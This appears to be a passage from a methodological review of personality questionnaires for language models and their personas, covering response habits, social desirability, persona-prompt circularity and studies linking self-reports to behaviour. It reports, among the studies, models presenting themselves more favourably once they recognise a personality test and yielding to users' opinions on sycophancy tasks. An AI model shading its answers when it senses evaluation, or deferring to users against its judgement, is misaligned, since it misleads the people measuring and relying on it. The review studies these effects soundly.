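| W | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| X | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Y | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 |

Self-reported risk-taking correlates with risky choices at .80 in the two unbalanced columns and at zero, the true value, in the two balanced columns. If the researcher had always labeled the risky lottery A and kept the forward-only questionnaire, the correlation would have been −.80, and the models' choices would have seemed to contradict their self-reports.

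The example assumes that a model biased toward high numbers is also biased toward option B. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable from one questionnaire to another and from one task to another, but less stable between questionnaires and tasks. If the two biases correlated at only .30 across models, the spurious correlation in the example would fall from .80 to .24. Their data are therefore strong evidence that bias contaminates questionnaires and tasks separately, but weaker evidence about how much bias inflates the correlation between the two, which Meyer and colleagues did not set out to estimate.

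Some recent models have label habits, meaning they tend to pick the same letter whichever option it marks. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, such as loyalty against fairness. They collected 40 answers per dilemma and swapped the labels for half of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter under both labelings on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11, and GPT-5.5 on none. A model with no preference at all would do so on about six by chance.

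The habit depended heavily on how the researchers ran the model. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the same letter in 61% of dilemmas through a subscription tool, 39% through the developer's API and 22% when it could reason before answering. DeepSeek's rate fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning. An indifferent model would keep the same letter more than 22% of the time by chance, so that rate is little evidence of a habit. A persona study that demands a one-letter answer with reasoning switched off is more exposed to this habit than one that lets the model reason first.

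Swapping the labels keeps this habit out of the behavior score, but it can't recover a preference the model never expressed. A model that always answers B will score 50% on every dilemma, the same as a model that is evenly divided between the two options. Won and colleagues point out that an auditor could mistake one for the other. In a study of self-reports, a model that always answers B would add a meaningless middling score to the behavioral data and probably weaken any real correlation between self-reports and behavior.

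These habits also don't look much like human yes-saying. In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five somewhat older models on questions about legal texts. When he reworded neutral English questions ("Valid" or "Void"?) as yes/no questions, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent neutral option. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

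Braun's counts leave some doubt about his conclusion that the models favor the word "no" whatever it means. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" meant that the clause was valid. All five models gave that answer less often than they had picked the equivalent option in the neutral version. GPT-4o gave it 1,476 times, compared with 2,129 in the neutral version. A tendency to reject whatever proposition the question contains would fit both results better than a preference for one word.

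### Answers that make the respondent look good

Socially desirable answering is a different problem, because it depends on the item's content. A model that favors socially desirable answers will agree with "I value cooperation over competition" and disagree with "I start quarrels". Its mean responses to forward- and reverse-keyed items move in opposite directions, as they would if the model were more agreeable. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this tendency is part of θ, not b. Reverse-keyed items therefore cannot remove it, and some of the 10% to 19% of variance that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may come from desirable answering.

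The best-known early evidence is in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), for which Salecha, Ireland and colleagues put between one and 20 items of a Big Five questionnaire into each chat. With 20 items instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable and as less neurotic, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, probably because it could tell that it was taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify such a test from five items with over 90% accuracy, and announcing the test in the prompt had about the same effect as showing five items. Rewording every item in the reverse direction cut the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with items might account for some of the original shift, but not all of it.

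In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each play 50 characters with known Big Five scores. Each character answered 60 items twice, once with the instruction to be honest and once with the instruction to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted all nine models' answers in the desirable direction on all five traits.

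The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally flattering, and the model had to say which one fitted the character better, and by how much. This balance greatly reduced the effect of the instruction to impress, almost to zero for some models and traits. The scores also matched the characters' assigned traits less closely, although most correlations stayed above .50. Some of that loss may be due to collecting 30 answers instead of 60.

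Instructing a model to make a good impression shows how far it can shift its answers, but reveals little about how far it shifts them when asked to be honest. The size of the effect is also easy to misread, because Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters. If every character's agreeableness score rises by about the same amount, this figure is very large, yet the order of the characters and any correlation with their behavior stay the same. Desirable answering would distort a persona study if it raised some characters' scores more than others. That is plausible, because a very disagreeable shopkeeper's score has more room to rise than Marta's.

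Desirable answers can also be accurate. If developers train a model to be considerate, it may describe itself as considerate and then act that way. A correlation across models between self-description and behavior would then be real, wherever the tendency came from.

### Why stable profiles do not settle the matter

Answers that stay the same across repeated runs can still be an artifact of how a model responds. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological instruments to nine models five times each in English and in Chinese. Repeated runs agreed closely. A classifier using the answers to individual items identified the model about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Its accuracy still reached up to 78% when it was trained on one language and tested on the other.

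A response habit can be as repeatable as a trait. The five models that gave one number to all 300 items would have perfect test-retest reliability, and a classifier could use those numbers to help recognize them. Shao and colleagues did not separate traits from response bias. They interpret their profiles as response tendencies, not personalities, and say that researchers still have to test whether the profiles predict behavior. Their nine models shared high agreeableness and low endorsement of social dominance, a pattern that a bias toward high or low numbers would not easily produce alone. But this pattern describes only what the models have in common, and socially desirable answering would produce it too.

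*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) gives better evidence that models differ in more than bias. Ten models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is, and repeated every rating five times. Because every model rated the same words, the researchers could subtract both the rating tendency that models shared for each word and each model's general lean toward high or low numbers. This left each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, which on average made up 16.9% of the variance, far more than chance would produce. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. Models therefore show stable individual differences, at least in judgments about words, but Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict anything a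 model does.

### From differences between models to differences between personas

Most of this evidence compares models, and much of it does not transfer to personas played by one model. As with the shopkeepers played by Models A, B and C, a bias that a model brings equally to every persona does not change the correlation across its personas. Only a bias that differs between personas can create one. Persona prompts also make the trait vary widely, since the researcher writes some characters to be kind and others to be nasty. The 81% to 90% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of the variance between personas is bias.

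The available evidence suggests a much lower share. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave each model profiles of real Lithuanian employees, listing facts such as age, education and job role. Forward and reverse items correlated negatively in all 31 models checked, the opposite of Meyer and colleagues' result. By the covariance rule, the simulated employees differed more in attitudes than in bias. The profiles contained no personality adjectives, so a prompt like Marta's should separate the characters even more. However, the models answered all the items in one go, which may have helped them stay consistent.

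Average yes-saying in that audit was also mild, at 0.24 human standard deviations above the real employees' level. The larger problem was the narrow spread of answers mentioned earlier, as models avoided the endpoints and overused the midpoint. If a model pushes every character's answers toward the middle, some differences between characters disappear when it rounds to a whole number. Always picking option B likewise removes differences in behavior, because the kind and the nasty shopkeeper then make identical choices. Within one model, a fixed habit is more likely to hide a relationship than to create a false one.

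The exception is a habit that changes with the character. The words "very agreeable" might lead a model to agree with any statement and also to accept whatever a customer proposes. Marta would then score too high on a questionnaire made up of forward items, and she would give larger discounts for a reason that has little to do with kindness. Researchers can test for this by estimating each persona's bias separately, as (F + R)/2 − m, and checking whether it rises and falls with the behavior score. If it does, the correlation would come from the prompt, acting through the model's habits.

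## The persona prompt as a common cause of answers and behavior

A persona study can produce a correlation without any response habit. Marta's prompt says that she is very agreeable, and a model that has just read those words produces both her questionnaire answers and her discounts. The prompt is therefore a common cause of the two measurements. That suggests an argument that the whole design is circular:

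1. The persona prompt states a trait or implies it.
2. The model turns the prompt into questionnaire answers.
3. The same model turns the same prompt into behavior.
4. Nothing else that differs between the personas affects both.

If all four premises hold, a correlation between answers and behavior shows only that the model read the prompt twice. It is no evidence that the answers predict anything the researcher could not have predicted from the prompt. (The word "circularity" also has another use in this field. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, applies it to a model that writes a survey answer and then converts its own answer into a number.)

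### A script that gets the same result

A very short computer program can satisfy all four premises. It searches the prompt for "agreeable" or "disagreeable", reads the qualifier before it, and converts the phrase to a level from 1 to 9. Given a questionnaire item, it looks up the level in a table and prints a rating. When a customer asks for a discount, it gives two dollars per level. For "extremely agreeable", it prints a 5 and gives $18. Across nine shopkeepers, one at each level, its self-ratings and discounts correlate at .98. The correlation is below 1 only because the ratings are rounded to whole numbers.

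The script would pass most of the usual checks. Its test-retest reliability and Cronbach's alpha are perfect. It would also show excellent discriminant validity if it had separate tables for the other four traits and the researcher varied the traits independently. Passing these checks therefore does not answer the circularity argument.

For the script, or for a model that works like it, the correlation is easy to calculate. If a is the correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the self-report, b is the correlation between that level and the behavior, and the remaining variation in the two scores is unrelated, then

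r = a · b

Suppose the wording of the prompts correlates .90 with the 30 shopkeepers' self-reports and .67 with their discounts. The prompt alone would then produce a correlation of .60 between the two, which accounts for the entire result that looked impressive beside the human benchmark. The prompt corresponds to the shared method M in the earlier formula. Unlike a rating habit, it is also how the researcher varies the trait, so removing it would remove the personas.

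Unlike the script, a language model can handle a prompt that never names the trait, such as "Marta lends her tools to neighbors and forgets to ask for them back", and a task that nobody put in a table. It can fail at either, so a high correlation shows that the model interpreted the description in much the same way in two different formats. A developer who wants a consistently warm customer service bot might find this useful. But this result describes how the model follows prompts, and a researcher who reports that the questionnaire predicts behavior is making a stronger claim.

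### Traits are common causes in people too

Someone who trusts persona questionnaires could reply that human personality tests also rely on a common cause. An agreeable shopkeeper endorses "I value cooperation over competition" and gives discounts because she is agreeable. Psychologists who believe in traits treat the trait as the cause of both, and they count the resulting correlation in the test's favor. It seems unfair to count it against a test just because the common cause is written in a prompt.

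The objection is right that a common cause is not a defect, but a researcher who writes a persona already knows its traits. Nobody can look up a person's agreeableness, so a questionnaire that correlates only .20 with discounts still gives an employer new information. A developer who wrote "very agreeable" in Marta's prompt learns little from her score of 4.75, unless the score contains information about her behavior that the prompt did not. The useful test is whether answers predict behavior when the prompt is held fixed.

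Statistically, this is a partial correlation. If P is the trait level in the prompt, X the self-report and Y the behavior, then

r(XY given P) = (r_XY − r_XP · r_YP) / √[(1 − r_XP²)(1 − r_YP²)]

With the figures above, the numerator is .60 − .90 × .67, so the partial correlation is about zero. If self-reports and discounts had correlated at .70 instead of .60, the partial correlation would be about .30. The questionnaire would then be measuring something about the shopkeepers that the stated trait level leaves out.

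No questionnaire can pass this test if every run uses the same persona prompt. Suppose a researcher runs Marta's prompt 50 times, with the questionnaire in one chat and the haggling in another. The prompt and model stay the same, and only random sampling varies, independently in each chat, so the expected correlation between answers and discounts is zero however good the questionnaire is. Similarly, if agreeableness were the only link between people's answers and their discounts, people with exactly the same agreeableness would show no correlation.

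For a fair test, something has to vary that lasts from one chat to the next and that the researcher did not write down as the trait. The researcher could create 50 shopkeepers who are all "very agreeable" but have different life stories, or give Marta's prompt to many different models. If the models that rate Marta higher also give larger discounts, the answers reveal how each model interprets "very agreeable", which nobody could learn from the prompt. (Response habits could produce the same pattern, so the researcher would have to rule those out.)

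The circularity argument is strong when the prompt is a list of trait adjectives but much weaker when it is a long biography, because nobody can say in advance how agreeable a character the model will infer from the biography. A questionnaire may be an easy way to find out.

### Items and tasks that mean similar things

Questionnaires and behavioral tasks often describe the same conduct in similar words. For example, the questionnaire item "I value cooperation over competition" is close in meaning to the task option "Suggest a compromise to the customer". A language model learns from text which statements tend to go together, so a persona prompt that makes it endorse the item will probably also make it choose the option, even if the prompt contains nothing about agreeableness.

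Psychologists have long argued about a human version of this problem. In *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?*, Passini and Norman (1966) had students rate the personalities of people they had spent less than 15 minutes with. The ratings formed much the same five dimensions as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students could hardly have observed which traits went together in near-strangers, so they must have relied on prior beliefs, known as an implicit personality theory. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade later argued that these beliefs largely reflect similarities in the meanings of trait words, and that they distort any rating made from memory. Defenders of traits answered that the beliefs may be accurate, since people form them by watching others.

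Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) applied the argument to questionnaires in *Predicting Survey Responses*. They used text-analysis algorithms to calculate how similar survey items were in meaning, without using anyone's answers. For surveys about leadership and motivation at work, these similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in how people's answers were related. The algorithms did much worse on a personality test, so human answers about personality apparently depend on more than the meaning of the items. A language model has far less than a person to draw on besides text, so there is reason to expect meaning to matter more in its answers.

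Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how much models rely on obvious wording. Standard items often name their trait, as when a Big Five item about agreeableness mentions a "forgiving nature". The researchers rewrote 84 items from a Big Five questionnaire and a personal values questionnaire to make what they measure less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in eight models' item scores on the original Big Five items and 24% on the rewritten ones. The drop on the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and not statistically significant. Some of the consistency in a model's self-report therefore seems to come from recognizing what the items are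 about, although the rewritten items may also measure the trait less precisely.

Rewriting the items strengthened the average agreement between the questionnaires and behavior, whereas a simple theory of shared wording would predict weaker agreement. The study measured behavior as the probability each model assigned to prepared replies to real users' messages. Human raters had established which traits and values the replies expressed. These replies rarely contain obvious trait words. Explicit wording in a questionnaire can apparently hide a relationship with behavior if the behavior measure lacks the same wording.

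The same study casts doubt on the premise that a persona prompt shapes a model's behavior as readily as its answers. Song and colleagues gave seven models demographic personas, such as an elderly or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for shifts in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged .60 for the longer of two values questionnaires and −.03 for the probabilities the models assigned to replies, so the personas had a humanlike effect on the questionnaire answers but not on the reply probabilities. This is only indirect evidence about Marta, because her prompt names a trait rather than a demographic group, and because the probability of a fixed reply is not the same as a free choice.

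Language models also have something like an implicit personality theory, and it doesn't always match human data. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 write 2,000 three-phrase personas and a later version of GPT-4 fill in questionnaires for them. The word "extroverted" appeared in only eight of the descriptions, yet the answers to ten Big Five items grouped clearly into the five traits. The correlations between traits were less humanlike. Extraversion correlated .50 with psychopathy (about zero in people) and −.26 with conscientiousness (.21 in people). Part of the difference may come from the kinds of characters GPT-4 invents, since the correlations changed when the researchers asked for film characters. But if a model associates sociability with callousness, it will probably make sociable characters act callously as well as describe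 themselves that way. Their self-reports would then predict their behavior because both reflect the same mistaken association.

The circularity is greatest when the persona itself comes from a questionnaire. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira et al., 2026) started with 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had given to a 24-item personality test in earlier research. Five models each wrote a character description from every set, then answered the same test and a Big Five questionnaire as those characters. Some descriptions paraphrase the test. One character "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", while an item asks, "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" Extraversion scores on the two tests correlated between .94 and .99, depending on the model. Correlations this high would be extraordinary in people, but these models answered questions about sociability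 with a paraphrase of earlier answers about sociability in their prompts.

The generated descriptions also included details that nobody had specified. When Amidei and colleagues gave every character the maximum score on psychoticism (a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behavior), the share of characters whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as non-binary rose from 3% to 97%. A model-written prompt can therefore bring the model's stereotypes, along with the trait the researcher intended to vary, into both the questionnaire answers and the behavior.

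### Thirteen questionnaires and one model

Serapio-García and colleagues make the main case for validity in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 after a 2023 preprint. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that the method makes it possible to test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behavior.

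The simplest circularity argument does not apply to the validation of the questionnaires, because the 50 biographies used there contained lines like "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli" and no personality adjectives. Each model had to infer a personality from such details, and some could not. Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at an average of .90 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, .82 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, .69 for the small Flan-PaLM 8B and .28 for Mistral 7B Instruct. For all six models without instruction tuning, the average was within .05 of zero.

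The scores behind these correlations still have more in common than a trait. The researchers used the same 1,250 combinations of biography, introduction and answer format for every test so that they could match the scores. If one answer format pushes a model toward high numbers, it does so on both questionnaires, though reverse-keyed items would cancel some of the effect. The two questionnaires also cover similar topics in similar words.

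The 11 criterion tests have the same weakness, because they were also questionnaires that the same model answered. Two measured positive and negative emotions, four measured aggression, three measured personal values and two measured belief in one's own creativity. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with valuing conformity and .59 with valuing security. In the larger instruction-tuned models, higher agreeableness went with less reported aggression, and higher neuroticism went with more reported negative emotion, as in people.

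A model that understood the items and answered them coherently for each biography would produce all of these results even if it had no tendency to behave conscientiously or aggressively. Serapio-García and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that the abilities behind language comprehension also help models connect personality with emotions and behaviors related to it in meaning. The criterion correlations are good evidence that large instruction-tuned models have learned how traits, values and emotions are related in people, but weak evidence about how those models behave.

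### Social media posts scored by an outside tool

Serapio-García and colleagues recognized that common method bias could produce agreement among questionnaires, so they designed another experiment to address it. Four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) wrote social media posts as 2,250 personas. Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text, then scored the posts. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with the scores for their posts at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

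Scoring the posts with an outside tool removes two of the possible explanations, because the models did not rate their own posts and the posts had no rating scale on which a preference for high numbers could show. This is an improvement on validating one questionnaire against another.

But the prompts in this experiment also contained trait adjectives. They combined the 50 neutral biographies with 45 trait settings (nine levels of each of five traits), and the same prompts produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A slightly longer version of the script could also produce both. For "extremely anxious", it would tick 5 on the neuroticism items and print a post from a list of worried sentences. The real posts also expressed the trait openly. When Flan-PaLM 540B played extremely neurotic characters, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous".

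The published figures allow a rough check of how much the prompt alone could explain. In the single-trait experiments, questionnaire scores for 11 of the 12 models correlated at .80 or more, on average, with the trait level in the prompt. Scores for the posts correlated with that level at .68 to .82, depending on the model, with a mean of about .77. If the prompt were the only link between questionnaire and posts, their expected correlation would be the product of these two correlations. That product is .62 if the questionnaire scores correlate with the prompt at .80, and it approaches .77 as that correlation approaches 1. The observed .67 lies within this range. The calculation is crude because it mixes two kinds of correlation coefficient and somewhat different sets of prompts, but it gives no sign that the questionnaire contributed anything beyond the prompt.

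The comparison with people is also less favorable than it looks. The human correlation of .38 comes from people who answered questionnaires and wrote posts without a written description of their personality to follow. The correlation of .67 is between two texts that a model wrote from the same list of adjectives, so it is evidence that personality prompts work, which the study also aimed to show. The correlations between the prompted level and the posts show this more directly, without a questionnaire.

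### Personas with an outside reference

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, come closest to measuring how much of the agreement depends on the shared source. To judge simulated users whose real personality nobody knows, such as a persona built from one anonymous chat, they have the persona describe itself once and act twice.

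The self-description is an 18-item questionnaire covering six facets (narrower components of the Big Five), including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination. Each persona answers it five times in shuffled order. One behavior measure has 30 everyday situations with fixed options, each worth a preset number of points. The other has 18 open questions about concrete behavior, and an LLM judge scores the answers. Four models play the personas, and none of them is the judge.

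The researchers applied the method to 200 personas built from real chatbot conversations and to 75 well-known characters and public figures. Visitors to the Personality Database website had voted on the personalities of the well-known group, which provided an outside reference. The researchers built these 75 personas in five ways, from stating the traits outright to supplying only quotations.

| What the prompt contained | Behavior and self-report | Behavior and community ratings |
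|---|---|---|
| Name and stated traits | .92 | .89 |
| Name only | .85 | .69 |
| Encyclopedia passages, name removed | .81 | .62 |
| Description written from quotations, name removed | .81 | .57 |
| Quotations, name removed | .74 | .52 |

Each figure in the table is a correlation across the six facets of a single persona, averaged over personas, models and both behavior measures. The last column averages figures that the researchers report for each model. Correlating within a persona tends to give high numbers. If a model makes every character curious and even-tempered in every format, each persona's profiles will agree even though they contain no information specific to that persona.

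Correlations across personas, one facet at a time, are more comparable with the shopkeeper example. For the 75 well-known personas, the self-report correlated .80 with the scenario choices and .71 with the open answers. The community ratings correlated .57 and .52 with the same two measures, and .62 with the self-report. These correlations ignore differences in level. On a stricter index that penalizes such differences, the self-report's agreement was .75 with the scenario choices and .59 with the open answers.

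Zhang and colleagues point out that the drop from .80 to .57 could reflect noise in the votes as well as shared-model bias, and that they can't separate the two. A short calculation shows that noise alone could produce the drop. Suppose the self-report, the scenario choices and the votes all reflect one trait and share nothing else. The three correlations would then be .80, .62 and .57 if the trait accounted for 87% of the variance in the self-reports, 74% in the scenario choices and 44% in the votes. That would make the votes a poor measure of the trait, which is plausible, especially as they covered only the broad Big Five traits and not the six facets.

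The correlation between self-reports and community ratings depended on the kind of prompt. It was .95 when the prompt stated the traits, and about .30 when the prompt contained only dialogue or a description based on it. The higher figure is a clear example of circularity, because the stated traits overlapped with the ratings used as the reference, so the model's questionnaire answers repeated the community's opinion from the prompt.

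With quotations alone, self-reports still correlated with scenario choices at .68 across the fictional characters and .81 across the real people, so a persona can evidently be consistent without being accurate. Most likely, each model inferred a personality for the speaker from the quotations, whether or not it matched the public's impression, and used it for both the questionnaire and the scenarios. If so, the two measurements share both the prompt and one model's interpretation of it, and another model might interpret the same quotations differently.

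Zhang and colleagues ran two checks on whether the agreement was specific to particular facets and personas. First, they applied Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod criteria to the self-report and the two behavior measures. All the criteria were met in 68% of tests for the well-known personas, and in 75% and 63% for the two sets built from chatbot conversations. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. Creative imagination often failed. Among the well-known personas, its scores from different methods correlated more strongly with each other than with other facets measured by the same method in only 18% of tests. Second, they tried to match each well-known persona's behavior to the right self-report out of 75. They succeeded 15% of the time with the scenario choices and 10% with the open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance.

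A general response style can't fully explain these results, because a habit that raised all six facets together would not separate them. The prompt could still explain them, since a script that read six trait levels and looked up an answer for each would easily pass both checks.

Encouragingly, the five kinds of prompt rank in the same order in both columns of the table, apart from a near-tie in the middle. A researcher without outside ratings could therefore have used the agreement between self-report and behavior to identify which kind of prompt produced the most recognizable characters. This may be partly because more explicit prompts raise the values in both columns, so the researchers also compared individual personas, leaving out the two kinds of prompt that named the character. Personas whose behavior on one measure agreed more closely with their self-report also tended to match the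 community ratings more closely on the other measure, but the correlation was only .22. Same-source agreement seems to contain some information about accuracy, but too little to judge any single persona.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure a diagnostic of internal consistency and use it only to compare ways of building personas. They say that their checks cannot rule out shared-model bias. As a remedy, they suggest obtaining the self-description from a separate model or, where possible, from the human user whom the persona is supposed to represent.

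## When the model can see its own questionnaire answers

If Marta fills in her questionnaire and then haggles in the same chat, the model generates every offer from a text that contains "I value cooperation over competition" and her rating of 5. Taking the self-description from a separate model, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would also remove this more direct link between answers and behavior.

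Two things could then explain why a Marta with high ratings gives large discounts. One is a stable state, meaning something lasting in the model, or in the model combined with its persona prompt, that shapes both the ratings and the discounts. The other is context priming, in which earlier text in the conversation influences what the model does next. That text includes the questions as well as the answers, so a page of statements about cooperation might make Marta generous whatever she ticked.

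Having Marta haggle in a new chat that doesn't contain the questionnaire helps to tell a stable state from priming. A stable state should still link her ratings to her discounts there, whereas priming cannot.

### Questions that change behavior in people

Answering questions can change what people do, too. In one early experiment, 4% of people agreed to volunteer when asked, compared with 31% of the 45 people who had first predicted whether they would agree. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect, and it is usually much smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who answered the questions would rank at about the 59th percentile of those who did not.

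Even this may be too optimistic for some uses. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), whose own review reached a different conclusion, wrote in a commentary that the case for using the effect in public health is limited. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* that the effect may also bias randomized trials, because a questionnaire meant only to measure people may change them.

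Wood and colleagues found little support for cognitive dissonance (discomfort when one's words and acts conflict) as the cause, or for the idea that questions work by bringing attitudes to mind. The first finding counts against the obvious explanation, that people want to be consistent. That desire is also on Podsakoff and colleagues' list of things one person can bring to two measures.

If the questionnaire makes every shopkeeper more generous by the same amount, the correlation between ratings and discounts stays the same, as it does when all personas share a response habit. Priming raises the correlation only if shopkeepers with high ratings increase their discounts more than the others do.

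### What a visible answer does to a model

Researchers can delete a language model's memory of one answer and leave everything else in place, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a city, then let it revise its answer. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Most trials also included advice, supposedly from another model.

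Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With its earlier answer visible and no advice, it never changed. The question was in the text both times, so the difference came from seeing the answer. However, both answers were to the same factual question, whereas a discount and a rating of 5 are different kinds of response, so the effect may not carry over.

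*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) studies a similar case in which the act comes before the questionnaire. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted its stated attitudes toward the view in an essay it had just written, and shifted them more when the prompt presented the choice of essay as free. People do the same, and psychologists usually explain it by a need for consistency.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues objected that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's responses drastically, and called the results "context window effects". Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), who had run the original study, replied that they had only claimed that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. Either account gives a reason to worry about leaving the questionnaire in the chat in a persona study.

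### Asking about one behavior instead of a trait

Kocielnik and colleagues' June 2026 study is the most direct test of how much this matters for self-reports. Han and colleagues had earlier measured self-reports and behavior in separate conversations and found little agreement between them. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected this was partly because the conversations were separate and partly because Big Five traits are too broad to predict a single act well, even in people.

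They based a narrower questionnaire on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that the immediate cause of a deliberate act is the intention to perform it. The intention depends on the person's attitude to the act (is it a good idea?), the subjective norm (do others expect it?) and perceived behavioral control (am I able to do it?). Perceived control can also affect the act directly. A questionnaire for Marta would therefore replace "I am helpful" with "I intend to give a discount to customers who ask this week."

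The human benchmark of .47 for the correlation between intention and behavior comes from Armitage and Conner (2001). *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* reviewed 185 studies, 48 of which reported this correlation. All the studies that measured behavior did so after measuring intention. McDermott (2016) cites another review with an average correlation of .53, but adds that experiments give less convincing evidence that intention drives behavior. The largest analysis of such experiments included 47.

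The benchmark may also contain some common source bias. Intention and perceived control together correlated .55 with self-reported behavior and .44 with behavior that researchers observed or took from records. Armitage and Conner describe a study of tax evasion in which attitudes correlated with the evasion people admitted to but not with evasion recorded in official documents. The fair benchmark for a task scored by a rule is therefore probably a little below .47.

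### Eleven models and four tasks

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, on four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** The model plays 20 rounds of the card game that Han and colleagues used, in which turning over more cards is riskier.
- **Sycophancy**, which here means giving in to a user's opinion. The model takes a version of Han and colleagues' conformity test, with 52 moral dilemmas.
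- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer and rates its confidence again.
- **Implicit bias.** In a text version of the Implicit Association Test, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.

Each task had two policies, and the planned-behavior items covered one at a time. For sycophancy, the policies were using independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. In a typical item, the model rated its agreement with a statement that it intended to use independent judgment consistently on the study's moral dilemmas. The behavior score was usually an alignment score, which measured how well the model's conduct fit the policy named in the items. The Big Five questionnaire had 44 items and mentioned no policy.

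In the main experiment, the models had no persona. The researchers varied the settings instead, combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds. With two policies, this gave 54 runs per model and task. The researchers correlated self-reports with behavior across each model's runs, then averaged the correlations over models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, intention correlated .22 with risk-taking, .47 with sycophancy and .56 with honesty. With one other planned-behavior component included for each task, the average was .40, close to the human benchmark. For the implicit-bias task, the correlation was −.59. The Big Five correlations, counted as positive when they had the expected sign, were all between −.09 and .07.

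The comparison is uneven, so this result is weaker evidence about the Big Five than it seems. The planned-behavior items named one policy in half of the runs and the other policy in the rest, which gave both the ratings and the alignment scores an obvious reason to vary. The Big Five items were the same in every run. Within a typical model, the Big Five scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.13 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it by arguing that naming the target behavior makes the narrower questionnaire useful.

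The researchers also cite Cronbach's alpha as evidence that the Big Five scores were reliable, but alpha measures whether items within a questionnaire agree with one another. The correlations required differences between runs that would recur in another conversation. When they repeated a run with the same settings in another conversation, the two sets of Big Five scores correlated at only .01 to .10. With a reliability of .10, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of no more than .32 (the square root of .10), so the Big Five had almost no chance of predicting behavior across conversations in this experiment.

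### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

The researchers then gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with the same model and settings. The first two columns of figures show how well the self-report predicted behavior. The last two compare each measure with itself across the two arrangements.

| Task and predictor | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Self-report with self-report | Behavior with behavior |
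|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Risk-taking, intention | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The relation between intention and sycophancy disappeared. Most of the relation between attitude and honesty remained, and the implicit-bias relation stayed inverse. The drop for risk-taking was too small to distinguish from chance.

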